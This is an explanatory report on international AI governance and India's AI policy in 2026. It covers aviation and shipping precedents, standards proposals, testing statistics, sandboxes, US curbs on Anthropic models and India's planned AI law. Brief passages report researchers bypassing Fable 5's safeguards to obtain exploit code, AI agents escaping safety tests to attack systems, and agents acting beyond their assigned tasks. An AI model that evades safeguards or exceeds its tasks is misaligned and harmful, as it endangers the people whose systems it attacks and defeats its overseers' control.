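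The International Maritime Organization (IMO) now oversees the main safety treaty for ships, which dates from 1914, two years after the *Titanic* sank. Amendments to the current version take effect on a fixed date unless enough governments object, so slow ratification by a few countries can't delay them. A ship's flag state, the country where its owner has registered it, must inspect the ship and issue its certificates, though many governments delegate this to private firms.

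Shipowners can choose where to register their ships, and registries that depend on their fees have a reason to be lenient. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping tonnage, although most of the owners are elsewhere. Port inspections partly make up for this leniency. A government may board a foreign ship in its ports, check that it complies with the treaties and hold it until the owner makes repairs. A detained ship earns nothing, which gives even an owner who cares little about the IMO a reason to comply. Neighbouring countries share inspection results, and in Europe repeated detentions can lead to a ban.

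### Which of the conditions hold for AI

International safety systems for aircraft and ships work largely because an unsafe aircraft or ship also endangers foreigners, accidents are hard to hide, and countries can refuse entry. AI only partly meets these conditions.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 in August that the risks from frontier models "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). This is true of a model that can find flaws in banking software, but much less true of many ordinary uses of AI. A poor tutoring app in Nairobi, for example, mostly harms pupils in Nairobi. Governments have less reason to negotiate over such local harm, although companies may still want common rules to save money.

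Harm from AI can be nearly invisible, whereas a plane crash leaves wreckage, a flight recorder and a list of the dead, and the country where it happened has to investigate. In the Turkish experiment on mathematics tutoring, students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than the control group, and without that comparison nobody would have known. Chat logs could serve as a flight recorder for AI, but the companies hold them, and privacy law limits who else may read them.

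Refusing entry to an AI service is also harder because it arrives over the internet, though governments do have some power to do so. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the Italian data protection authority, then restored it with better privacy information and an age check. Such an order does little to stop people from using an open model they have already downloaded.

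Most countries also risk losing access to the strongest models. Importing countries enforce aviation standards by keeping unsafe planes out, but in June the United States showed that an exporting country can block a model's export. Washington therefore has more practical power over access than any importing country, and it can use that power with or without a common standard.

Aviation also has an advantage that Modi did not mention, because engineers know how to show that an airliner is safe. The rules require that a failure that would destroy the aircraft be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single broken part be able to cause it. Engineers can estimate this risk without flying a billion test hours, by measuring how often each part fails and calculating the chance that several fail together. They can't do this with a neural network, because its billions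 of parameters are not separate parts with known failure rates. Testers mostly have to run the whole system many times and see what it does.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, takes aviation and shipping as models. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, much as ICAO audits them, and leave each country to regulate its own companies. To enforce the scheme, members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries inputs such as advanced chips.

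Under this plan, members could enforce the standards without any government having to let international inspectors into its AI companies. Restricting chips is feasible, since few companies make them and the United States already restricts their export. The import ban seems much less practical, because a customs officer can't see whether someone used an uncertified model to design a shirt or answer the exporter's email. The plan could also hurt the countries Modi wanted to help. A poor country might fail certification because it has no regulator, and then lose access to the chips it needs to build an AI industry. ICAO deals with a similar problem by helping weak regulators improve, and an AI body would have to do the same.

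Lewis Ho and colleagues consider a wider range of institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). One would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, another would set safety standards and possibly monitor compliance, a third would promote access to the best models, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Modi asked for both standards and access in the same speech. A good reason to keep these functions in separate organisations is that one whose success depended on spreading a model widely might be reluctant to find it unsafe.

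A common objection is that a central body would act too slowly. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that such a body could be slow and brittle, and might have to weaken its rules to attract members. ICAO's two years would be a long time in AI, where Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months. This is a reason not to write detailed technical limits into a treaty, but it applies less to common procedures, such as a duty to test before release, which go out of date more slowly.

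More recent evidence suggests that governments agree on what to regulate but on little else. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, drawing on the same few international sources. Their definitions differ, however. Of the 17 that define the models they cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content produced, and only the EU and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while South Korea's threshold for safety duties is ten times higher, so the developer of a model between the two would have extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

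Agreeing on a common definition would be a modest first task for any new body. It would save companies some legal work and let governments compare results without having to adopt the same penalties.

### What exists in late 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. India's national standards body takes part, as do those of the United States and China. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI by assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and correcting mistakes. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it.

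*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) reviewed the field and found no certification of this kind, a gap ISO filled in 2023 with ISO/IEC 42001. The paper also explains how certification tends to fail. A company may display the symbol without changing what it does, or it may follow the programme faithfully and the programme may still miss its goal. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to the second failure because it certifies how a company manages AI, so a certified company could still sell a chatbot that gives children bad advice. The paper recommends emphasising criteria that stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical ones as AI changes.

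Modi wanted standards to help governance keep pace with innovation, but in the EU, late standards have helped delay it. If a company follows an official European standard written for the AI Act, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original 2025 deadline. The EU has since postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, partly because the standards were not ready.

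Public AI safety institutes do more of the testing. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. India, which was not a founding member, announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a group of universities and other research bodies under the IndiaAI Mission. The institutes mostly depend on companies' cooperation. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada agreed that their institutes would share information on evaluating models, explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

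In one of the network's exercises, nine members tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, which tens of millions of people speak in southern India. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI system that scored the answers did not always agree with human reviewers. Two countries using the same prompts could therefore reach different results if one of them relied on automatic scoring.

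The UN has the widest membership but the fewest means of enforcement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments, whose first meeting is due in Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy. The United States voted against appointing it. The panel's members include Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the committee that drafted India's AI guidelines.

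### Testing whether a system is safe by design

Parts of Modi's first proposal are testable, although it sounds more like a slogan than a requirement. An inspector could install a tutoring app with a child's account, leave the settings unchanged, and record which protections are on. She could switch off the filter that screens replies and see whether the app stops or keeps answering. She could also check the date on the company's list of foreseeable dangers. If the company wrote the list after finishing the product, safety was probably an afterthought.

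These checks find missing safeguards but don't measure how often the existing ones fail. Suppose an app gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations with a distressed pupil. Each test conversation then has a 0.999 chance of going well, and the chance that 3,000 independent ones all go well is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. So if a laboratory runs 3,000 conversations without a failure, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

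Software that imitates pupils can hold 30,000 conversations at low cost, but it is harder to establish that it behaves like real pupils. If the simulated pupils write in tidy sentences and state their distress in the first message, 30,000 successes would be weak evidence of how an AI system will respond to a teenager who hints at distress after two hours.

Developers and users also often change a system after the test. Aircraft makers must get approval for significant changes to a certified design, and a similar rule for AI would require a new test when a company replaces the underlying model. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies had signed by 10 November, developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from open models. A certificate issued to the original developer cannot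 cover an altered copy.

### One tutoring chatbot in three countries

Suppose a company sells an app that teaches mathematics to 14-year-olds in India, France and Kenya. Each country wants evidence that the app explains algebra correctly, gives hints before answers, resists attempts to start a sexual conversation and responds well to a pupil who mentions self-harm. A core test of these behaviours costs $60,000, and checks specific to each country cost another $20,000 per country. If every country requires its own full test, the company pays $240,000. If all three accept one core test, it pays $120,000. With ten countries, the totals would be $800,000 and $260,000.

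The figures are invented, but a common test generally means that each additional country adds only the local part of the testing, so the saving grows with the number of countries. This matters most to small firms and small markets. Without a common test, the company might well decide that entering Kenya is not worth the extra testing.

Much would still differ, as the table shows.

| | India | France | Kenya |
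|---|---|---|---|
| Languages to test | Hindi and others | French | English and Swahili |
| Parental consent to use a child's data | Under 18, from May 2027 | Under 15 | Under 18 |
| Helpline for a pupil in crisis | 14416 | 3114 | 116 |
| Curriculum | Several national and state boards | National | National |

France would also have to apply the EU's rules for high-risk AI from December 2027 if schools use the app to assess pupils and steer their learning. A common test could supply much of the evidence those rules require, but it could not show whether the app counts as high-risk.

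Medical device regulators already have a similar arrangement. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, but each still decides whether to allow the product on its market. This seems a better model for AI than full mutual recognition, in which one country's approval is enough everywhere.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on another country's tests. Other countries had relied heavily on the American approval of the aircraft, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the United States followed two days later. Several regulators then did more of their own checking before letting it fly again. If three countries accept the same test of a chatbot, a gap in that test affects all three. Each country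 should at least be able to see the full results and repeat a sample of the test conversations.

### The rival forums proposed at Évian

The executives and leaders at the lunch mostly agreed that they wanted common standards for frontier models, but they differed more on who should write them. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia thought standards would be "the most realistic to agree on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*.

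| Plan | Supporters at Évian | Likely members | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Amodei, Hassabis and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney | Democracies | United States |
| International forum | Altman | "Nations", in his words; democracies, in his colleague's | Probably the United States |
| Platform | Macron | "A couple of democracies" | Undecided, with G7 ministers to shape it |

The first two plans are more similar than they look. Altman asked for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and give impartial analysis of risks, Newsday reports. Although that could describe a UN agency, his colleague Chris Lehane told reporters that democratic countries would take part and the United States would lead, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Lehane added that creating standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models.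 Countries that accepted the standards could therefore expect to keep their access, which is close to the trusted-partner scheme that diplomats had discussed two days earlier.

Linking access to a security standard could help India, which had no alliance with Washington to rely on but could probably meet a written standard. The danger is that the country that controls access also writes the standard and can change it. The Next Web reports that Amodei wanted cooperation to include trade in chips and components that excluded China. Members might therefore have to accept trade policy along with safety tests.

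Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned in POLITICO that American companies could become unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mensch has an interest in saying so, since Mistral competes with those companies, but he is right that standards can favour some firms over others. A standard can require paperwork that only a large company can afford, or a test that suits the products of the firms that helped write it. For instance, a model whose safeguards fail in Marathi could still do well on an English-only safety test, while Sarvam would gain nothing on that test for making safeguards work in Marathi.

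This is a better argument for joining the committee than for avoiding standards, because if India and France stay out, they will probably still have to meet American requirements whenever they want American models.

A universal UN body would give India a vote and include China, as ICAO and the IMO do. China's inclusion matters for rules on dangerous models because a standard that Chinese developers ignore would leave much of the risk in place. But the United States has opposed a strong UN role, and nearly 200 governments would struggle to agree on tests for models that few of them have seen. A smaller group could write and publish the tests first, and other governments could adopt them later. The Financial Action Task Force spread its money-laundering rules in much this way. Aviation is a poor precedent for this approach because its founding treaty was open to nearly all countries from early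 on.

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites the task force as a model and asks G7 leaders to change the companies' proposal so that governments and civil society help write the standards and the result is enforceable. It wants enforcement because voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion". Brookings also wants the standards to cover companies' behaviour, such as whether they let smaller developers connect to their models. The paper also cites the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, as a model, but gets the committee's history wrong. Central bankers from ten leading economies created it in 1974, and it had more than thirty years of practice before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI body probably can't expect the same authority in its first years.

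The G7's record partly answers Brookings by showing that voluntary promises have some value. The G7 Research Group finds that members' compliance with the AI commitments it has assessed since 2018 averages 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects. But governments made those promises, many of them easy to keep, and Brookings is mainly concerned with companies. At Évian the leaders also backed common standards for assessing AI models, which Bitter describes as a unanimous agreement. However, they wrote only that policymaking benefits from such standards, so there is little to measure compliance against.

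In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, an idea that came from Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The authority can fine or expel brokers because American law requires most of them to belong. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave.

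### The ministerial planned for September

Macron said at Évian that the G7 would create its platform of democracies, and POLITICO reported that ministers would meet in September to shape it. That meeting appears to have slipped by a month, as the digital ministers held a formal meeting online on 20 October. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with his G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). This may have been an informal call, and it seems to have produced no published decision.

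India joined that meeting only for the item on minors. The G7 ministers discussed common standards without India, four months after Modi had asked the G7 for them.

The ministers made few decisions. According to 春夏冬, they considered a high-level group on frontier models, but only as an option. The case for such a group is fairly strong, since the G7 already divides the subject among four working groups, on digital policy, cybersecurity, financial cyber risks and foreign policy. The ministers wanted to build on the work of ISO, IEC, the European standards bodies and the network of safety institutes rather than create a new agency, which would probably take longer.

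Canada's idea would suit India better than a G7 group if it went ahead. Carney said a body like the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, would make sense for technology. That board monitors risks to the world's financial system and includes India and China. Solomon had also spoken with other G20 countries about AI safety. The G20 itself may not be a suitable place for this work while the United States holds its presidency. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reports that on 2 September the group's innovation ministers called on countries to avoid rules that would hinder innovation. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to bring international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

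Macron made more progress outside the G7. At a meeting he hosted in Paris on 9 November, governments and companies committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a public collection of tests. Developers promised to be able to shut their models down, including during training. The signatories also want governments and companies to share information about serious incidents, but they promised only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help.

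Neither India nor the United States was listed as a signatory to the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Canadian copy, in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six governments, and the Dutch copy published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta are missing from both copies. The declaration was still open to new signatures, so India may join later. Within a week, India signed a separate declaration with the United States and eight other countries on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

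The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The criticism is fair, because the signatories promise "strict compliance" only with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and many countries have none for frontier models. Still, the Paris text is the closest so far to Modi's second proposal, and it commits companies as well as governments. Companies that have promised to publish comparable results will find it harder to justify not doing so.

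### Regulatory sandboxes

A sandbox lets a regulator learn about a product before writing permanent rules for it. A firm applies with a plan, and the regulator decides which rules to relax and sets limits, such as 500 users and six months. The firm reports its results and any complaints. When the trial ends, the regulator may grant a full licence, ask for changes or stop the product.

Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016, and more than fifty countries have copied the idea. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, compared British firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not yet entered, and found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive. The regulator chooses which firms to admit, so the comparison may not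 remove every difference between the two groups, but the staggered entry dates make the result fairly credible.

This shows that sandboxes help the firms in them, but not that they make customers safer. Part of the benefit probably comes from investors mistaking admission for a sign of quality, and a parent might make the same mistake about a tutoring app. There is better evidence that firms learn from sandboxes. The British regulator reported in 2017 that about a third of the firms in its first group had significantly changed their business model after testing.

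The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. The EU has postponed the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the act for breaches during the test, but it remains liable if its product hurts somebody. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems in April 2025 and later publishing guides for other companies based on the experience. Those guides may be the sandbox's most useful result, since 12 places are too few to serve a whole industry.

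India has more experience with financial sandboxes than with AI ones. Its central bank has run a sandbox since 2019, with separate rounds for subjects such as retail payments and fraud. In August 2025, a committee the bank appointed recommended a sandbox for AI in finance. No general AI sandbox of the kind planned in MeitY's guidelines appears to have opened by early December 2026. An Indian sandbox for tutoring apps would need more than one authority, because an education ministry can't relax the data protection act.

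Modi asked for sandboxes alongside common standards, which suggests tests whose results several countries would accept. Financial regulators tried testing products across borders in 2019. Their international network received 44 applications and shortlisted eight, but firms found it hard to write a single plan that satisfied each country's rules. Countries could more easily run separate sandboxes, use the same reporting form and exchange the results.

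Even then, a sandbox is too small to find rare dangers. If 500 pupils use a tutoring app for a term and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as one pupil in about 170, by the same calculation as for the test conversations. At that rate, about 6,000 children in a million would be seriously harmed. A sandbox can reveal common problems, such as pupils copying the answers or parents misunderstanding the consent form. For anything rarer, regulators need large automated tests before release and reports of incidents afterwards.

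## India's access to foreign models and its plans for an AI law since July 2026

India needs models that can find dangerous software flaws before attackers do, and by early December 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had gained access to Mythos. The government cannot require companies to test their products unless a law allows it. By then it had promised an AI law but had not yet published a consultation paper on it.

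### Washington's assurance and the end of the controls

Eight days after Modi's speech, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, raised the June cut-off with American officials. He was in Washington for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. He said "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was to use models such as Anthropic's Claude in public services. According to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), the Americans told him access would not be an issue for "trusted partners".

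Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’*, quotes a more precise version from Krishnan: "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Krishnan added that he thought this was an assurance. It is a fairly weak one, because it comes from the Indian side and protects only the access that India already has. Krishnan also said that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. Such a review would reduce the government's need to recall models, because it could delay them instead. India might then face fewer sudden cut-offs but still wait months for the best models.

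The next day, 26 June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Foreign organisations had to wait, and Fable 5 was still restricted. Fortune (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier that month.

Washington lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the following day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the explanation missing from Lutnick's letter. Researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. The company still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers,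 which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised US officials earlier access to its strongest future models for testing before release.

Indian businesses got Fable 5 back with a new, slightly stricter classifier that also blocks more harmless programming requests. This did little for CERT-In, which needed Mythos. Fable 5 is designed not to do many cybersecurity tasks that could be either defensive or hostile, such as searching a program for flaws, and passes them to a weaker model. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. This is probably why Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, describes the restrictions on Mythos 5 as still in place in July, although the formal controls had ended.

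The Commerce Department can also withdraw access whenever it considers it appropriate, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica but were still waiting for Mythos too, so joining an American supply-chain initiative evidently did not make a country a trusted partner for every purpose.

### What CERT-In received

On 13 July, Krishnan said that India was still negotiating access to Mythos and that export restrictions remained a hurdle. CERT-In had meanwhile set up a "war room" to find and repair software flaws using other AI models. Krishnan called this a "dry run" for Mythos, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

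Reports differ on how good Krishnan said these substitutes were. Prokerala reports him as saying that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing, while Gupta quotes him as saying that the models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". These are very different claims. For example, if an attack takes ten steps and Mythos gets each step right 95% of the time, it would complete the whole attack about 60% of the time. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time, making it about two-thirds as good per step, would complete the attack about 1% of the time. The first version is more useful to a security agency, but no one can check it unless Krishnan says which tests he meant.

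CERT-In had gained access to Mythos by early November. Free Press Journal reports that on 3 November, sources at MeitY said the agency would begin experimenting with the model, and that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The agency would "slowly route" what it wanted to test, which suggests that it sends code to a model hosted elsewhere. The newspaper's introduction mentions limited datasets and an isolated environment, but the news agency report beneath it does not.

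The terms are not public. The sources did not say which version of Mythos CERT-In had, whether other agencies could use it, or what would happen if the US government reversed its decision.

At Évian, Modi had asked for access for democratic nations as a group, but India got access for one named agency, about six months after it started asking. The reports do not connect this with his speech. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should not settle for access at Washington's discretion. He wanted India to be treated the same as allies, or at least to have a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, warned that case-by-case approval could turn AI access into a bargaining tool. Both concerns are reasonable, but published criteria would protect India only if the US government agreed to follow them even when it was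 worried about security.

### Spending on Indian models

India is paying for its own models and computing power to protect itself against another cut-off. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the government has approved 20 models from 12 developers, including Sarvam. Some are general language models, and others are smaller models for particular industries. In October, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said the government was seeking another 10,000 AI chips and would reserve 3,000 of them for itself. He also saw a path to Indian-designed chips for running models, though not necessarily for training them, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026).

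The budget is modest for this purpose. The mission's allocation for 2026–27 is 10 billion rupees, or a little over $100 million, according to Omkar in *India's Multilayered, Decentralised and Principle-Driven AI Governance Framework*. That is about half the annual average of its five-year budget.

Officials also disagree about what the money is for. Gupta reports that the June cut-off strengthened the case for Indian frontier models. In September, however, ministry sources said that India had never mainly intended to build frontier models. They said it wanted models and applications that worked for its people, and so had no reason to join a pause in AI research, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). This position is closer to the government's economic advice from January. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem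 in India*, the Economic Survey's chapter on AI, argued that the country had too little capital, computing power and energy to pursue scale for its own sake.

On 9 November, officials described a much stricter policy, under which the government might ask critical departments, in Delhi and in the states, to avoid foreign frontier models completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Defence and aerospace were the main examples. Some defence bodies were already developing air-gapped language models, which run on machines with no connection to outside networks. The policy was still a proposal, and the officials did not say when the government would decide.

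One official said some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models. He didn't name the models or the test. If the figures were comparable, those Indian models would be better than the substitutes CERT-In was using in July, which Gupta describes as alternative frontier models. That seems very unlikely, because Sarvam's largest model scored well below a free OpenAI model of similar size in April. The official may have had a narrower task in mind, such as translation.

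### When a weaker model is good enough

The damage from a cut-off depends on what the model is used for. If CERT-In finds 1,000 flaws with Mythos and then loses access, the repaired flaws stay fixed, and its staff can carry on with a weaker model. The risk of a cut-off is a good reason to keep foreign models out of services that run continuously, such as tax offices, but not out of security testing.

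Using a weaker model for security testing carries its own risk, because attackers will not limit themselves to Indian models and could exploit flaws that only a better model finds. A complete ban on foreign frontier models in critical departments could also cover CERT-In, less than a week after news that it had Mythos. The government would at least need an exemption for testing.

Weaker models can still do a lot of useful work. On 15 October, CERT-In warned of attacks by AI agents that had got out of AI companies' safety tests and by agents run by criminals. Both exploited old, well-known weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026). Departments can repair those without Mythos, but they need staff and money to do it. Krishnan has encouraged them to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity.

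Secrecy gives defence a separate reason to avoid foreign models. To test a missile's control software with a model on an American server, an engineer has to send the code there, and assurances of continued access don't protect it. An air-gapped system solves this problem, as does a foreign open-weight model running on the ministry's own machines, provided that engineers check it for hidden behaviour. For secret work, it would therefore be more useful to regulate where a model runs than who made it.

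Gupta reports that many Indian companies are already evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, Chinese models of this kind that can run cheaply on computers in India. Bindra cautioned that Washington might see widespread adoption as a geopolitical signal. Companies that switch are unlikely to switch back quickly, because they would have to repeat their testing, training and certification. The American controls lasted less than three weeks, but they may have pushed some Indian customers towards China, which Pax Silica is meant to exclude.

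### Why the government decided it needed a law

The government has changed its position on AI regulation before. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law, although at about the same time MeitY mentioned regulating high-risk AI in its plans for a new digital law. In March 2024 the ministry ordered companies to get permission before releasing certain models in India, then withdrew the order after sharp criticism, according to Carnegie India (2024). In December 2025, a month after MeitY published its voluntary guidelines, the government told the upper house that a single law across all sectors was unnecessary at that stage.

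Vaishnaw publicly departed from this on 11 June 2026, when he told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law for AI. He argued that the world had changed greatly since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000 (Nadkarni, 2026). Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the Indian IT company Persistent Systems, describes the interview in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. The interview took place a day before the American directive and six days before Modi's speech, so neither can have prompted it.

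The act's age is a problem, but it doesn't explain the timing, because the committee behind the 2025 guidelines had discussed it and still recommended against a separate law. In July, Krishnan said that existing rules had so far been adequate for deepfakes and other AI-made content, but the time had "probably" come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). On 9 July he announced that the ministry would begin consulting interested groups and drafting the law.

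By 23 October, Vaishnaw was saying that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He did not say what had changed his mind, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The most likely explanation is that officials gradually became more worried about safety, especially cyberattacks. In early June the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until the end of the month to assess the gaps in their defences against frontier AI. In September, after some AI agents had acted beyond their assigned tasks, MeitY sources said they were tightening the rules on reporting such incidents. CERT-In's warning about stray and criminal agents came eight days before Vaishnaw's October speech.

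In September Vaishnaw had also compared AI with nuclear technology, saying AI was particularly complex to regulate because it was easier to imagine how to make a physical technology safe. His reasoning supports careful rules, though it could also support waiting to regulate.

The legal case for a new statute is stronger than the minister's remarks suggest. During the summer session of Parliament, an opposition member asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries" with legal immunity, a question the 2025 guidelines had left open. Junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that this depends on the service and on what the AI system does, Nadkarni reports. That may be legally correct, but it leaves companies and victims to find out in court, one product at a time, when a statute could settle the question for all of them.

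Courts are also handling complaints that platforms could deal with themselves, though most targets of deepfakes can't afford to sue. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes that linked a government minister, Nitin Gadkari, to alleged impropriety. The court asked why the platforms had no effective process for removing clearly abusive material without a court case.

### What the consultation paper would cover

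Vaishnaw announced the paper on 8 October and promised it within 30 days. He said it would form the basis for India's AI regulations, so it was not a draft law. The most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He also named deepfakes, teaching workers new skills and making sure nobody was left behind. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* adds psychological risks to the list.

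He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which Indian officials generally use to mean building legal requirements into the technology. For example, India's February rules on AI-made content require metadata that software can check for. He also said that industry would have to undertake the "bulk" of the regulation. This could mean that companies must test their products, report the results and face penalties for hiding failures, or it could mean voluntary codes much like those in the 2025 guidelines. His remarks do not make clear which he meant, and the law's effect depends mostly on that choice.

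Under the firmest measure he announced, the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only those companies will be able to bid for AI projects from central and state departments. This may not need a new law, and losing government business would be a significant penalty for companies. The list could also be a simple way to favour Indian suppliers.

Sector regulators may write much of the detail instead. MeitY sources said in November that tighter rules make sense in critical industries, but "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". The telecoms regulator had just published a draft framework that would require operators to have board-approved AI policies, dedicated safety committees and a system for reporting serious incidents. In June, the Reserve Bank had published draft guidance on the risks of financial models, including AI systems that banks buy from others. So the government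 has not abandoned the approach of its 2025 guidelines, and the new law may mainly cover what these sector rules leave out.

The table compares the announced contents with Modi's four proposals at Évian.

| Proposal at Évian | Related content announced in October | What the announcement lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-by-design systems | Safety in the use of AI | A duty on developers before release |
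| Common standards, tests and sandboxes | None | All three |
| Cooperation against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud | Deepfakes and false beliefs | Cooperation with other countries |
| Benefits for the Global South | Skills and inclusion in India | Anything for other countries |

The omission of foreign aid and diplomacy is unsurprising in a paper on Indian law. The omission in the second row is harder to excuse, because a national law could require tests and authorise sandboxes, and MeitY's own guidelines had recommended both sandboxes and common standards. Vaishnaw returned to standards on 23 October, urging the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He probably meant to include India, since Indian officials often cite a Stanford University ranking that put it third. This group is much smaller than Modi's comparison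 with aviation implied, and it would exclude most of the Global South.

Children are not a separate subject in the announced contents either, though the psychological risks could include harm from chatbots. Individual members of Parliament have made more specific proposals. In the summer session, Baijayant Panda proposed requiring parental permission for children under 13 to open social media or gaming accounts. Kartikeya Sharma proposed protective default settings and limits on use at night. Manish Tewari's bill would require platforms to anticipate risks to children and reduce them through design, which is close to what Modi meant by safe-by-design. Nadkarni expects none of these bills to advance because they do not come from the government.

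### The delay

The 30 days ended on 7 November. A few days earlier, Free Press Journal had said the ministry was in the process of releasing the consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

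There could be a good reason for this, since encryption protects bank transfers and official records, and a serious threat to it might require the ministry to rewrite the part on security. But advanced models will keep developing, and it is easiest to admit uncertainty in a consultation paper. MeitY could publish its questions about deepfakes, chatbots and liability now and add a chapter on encryption later.

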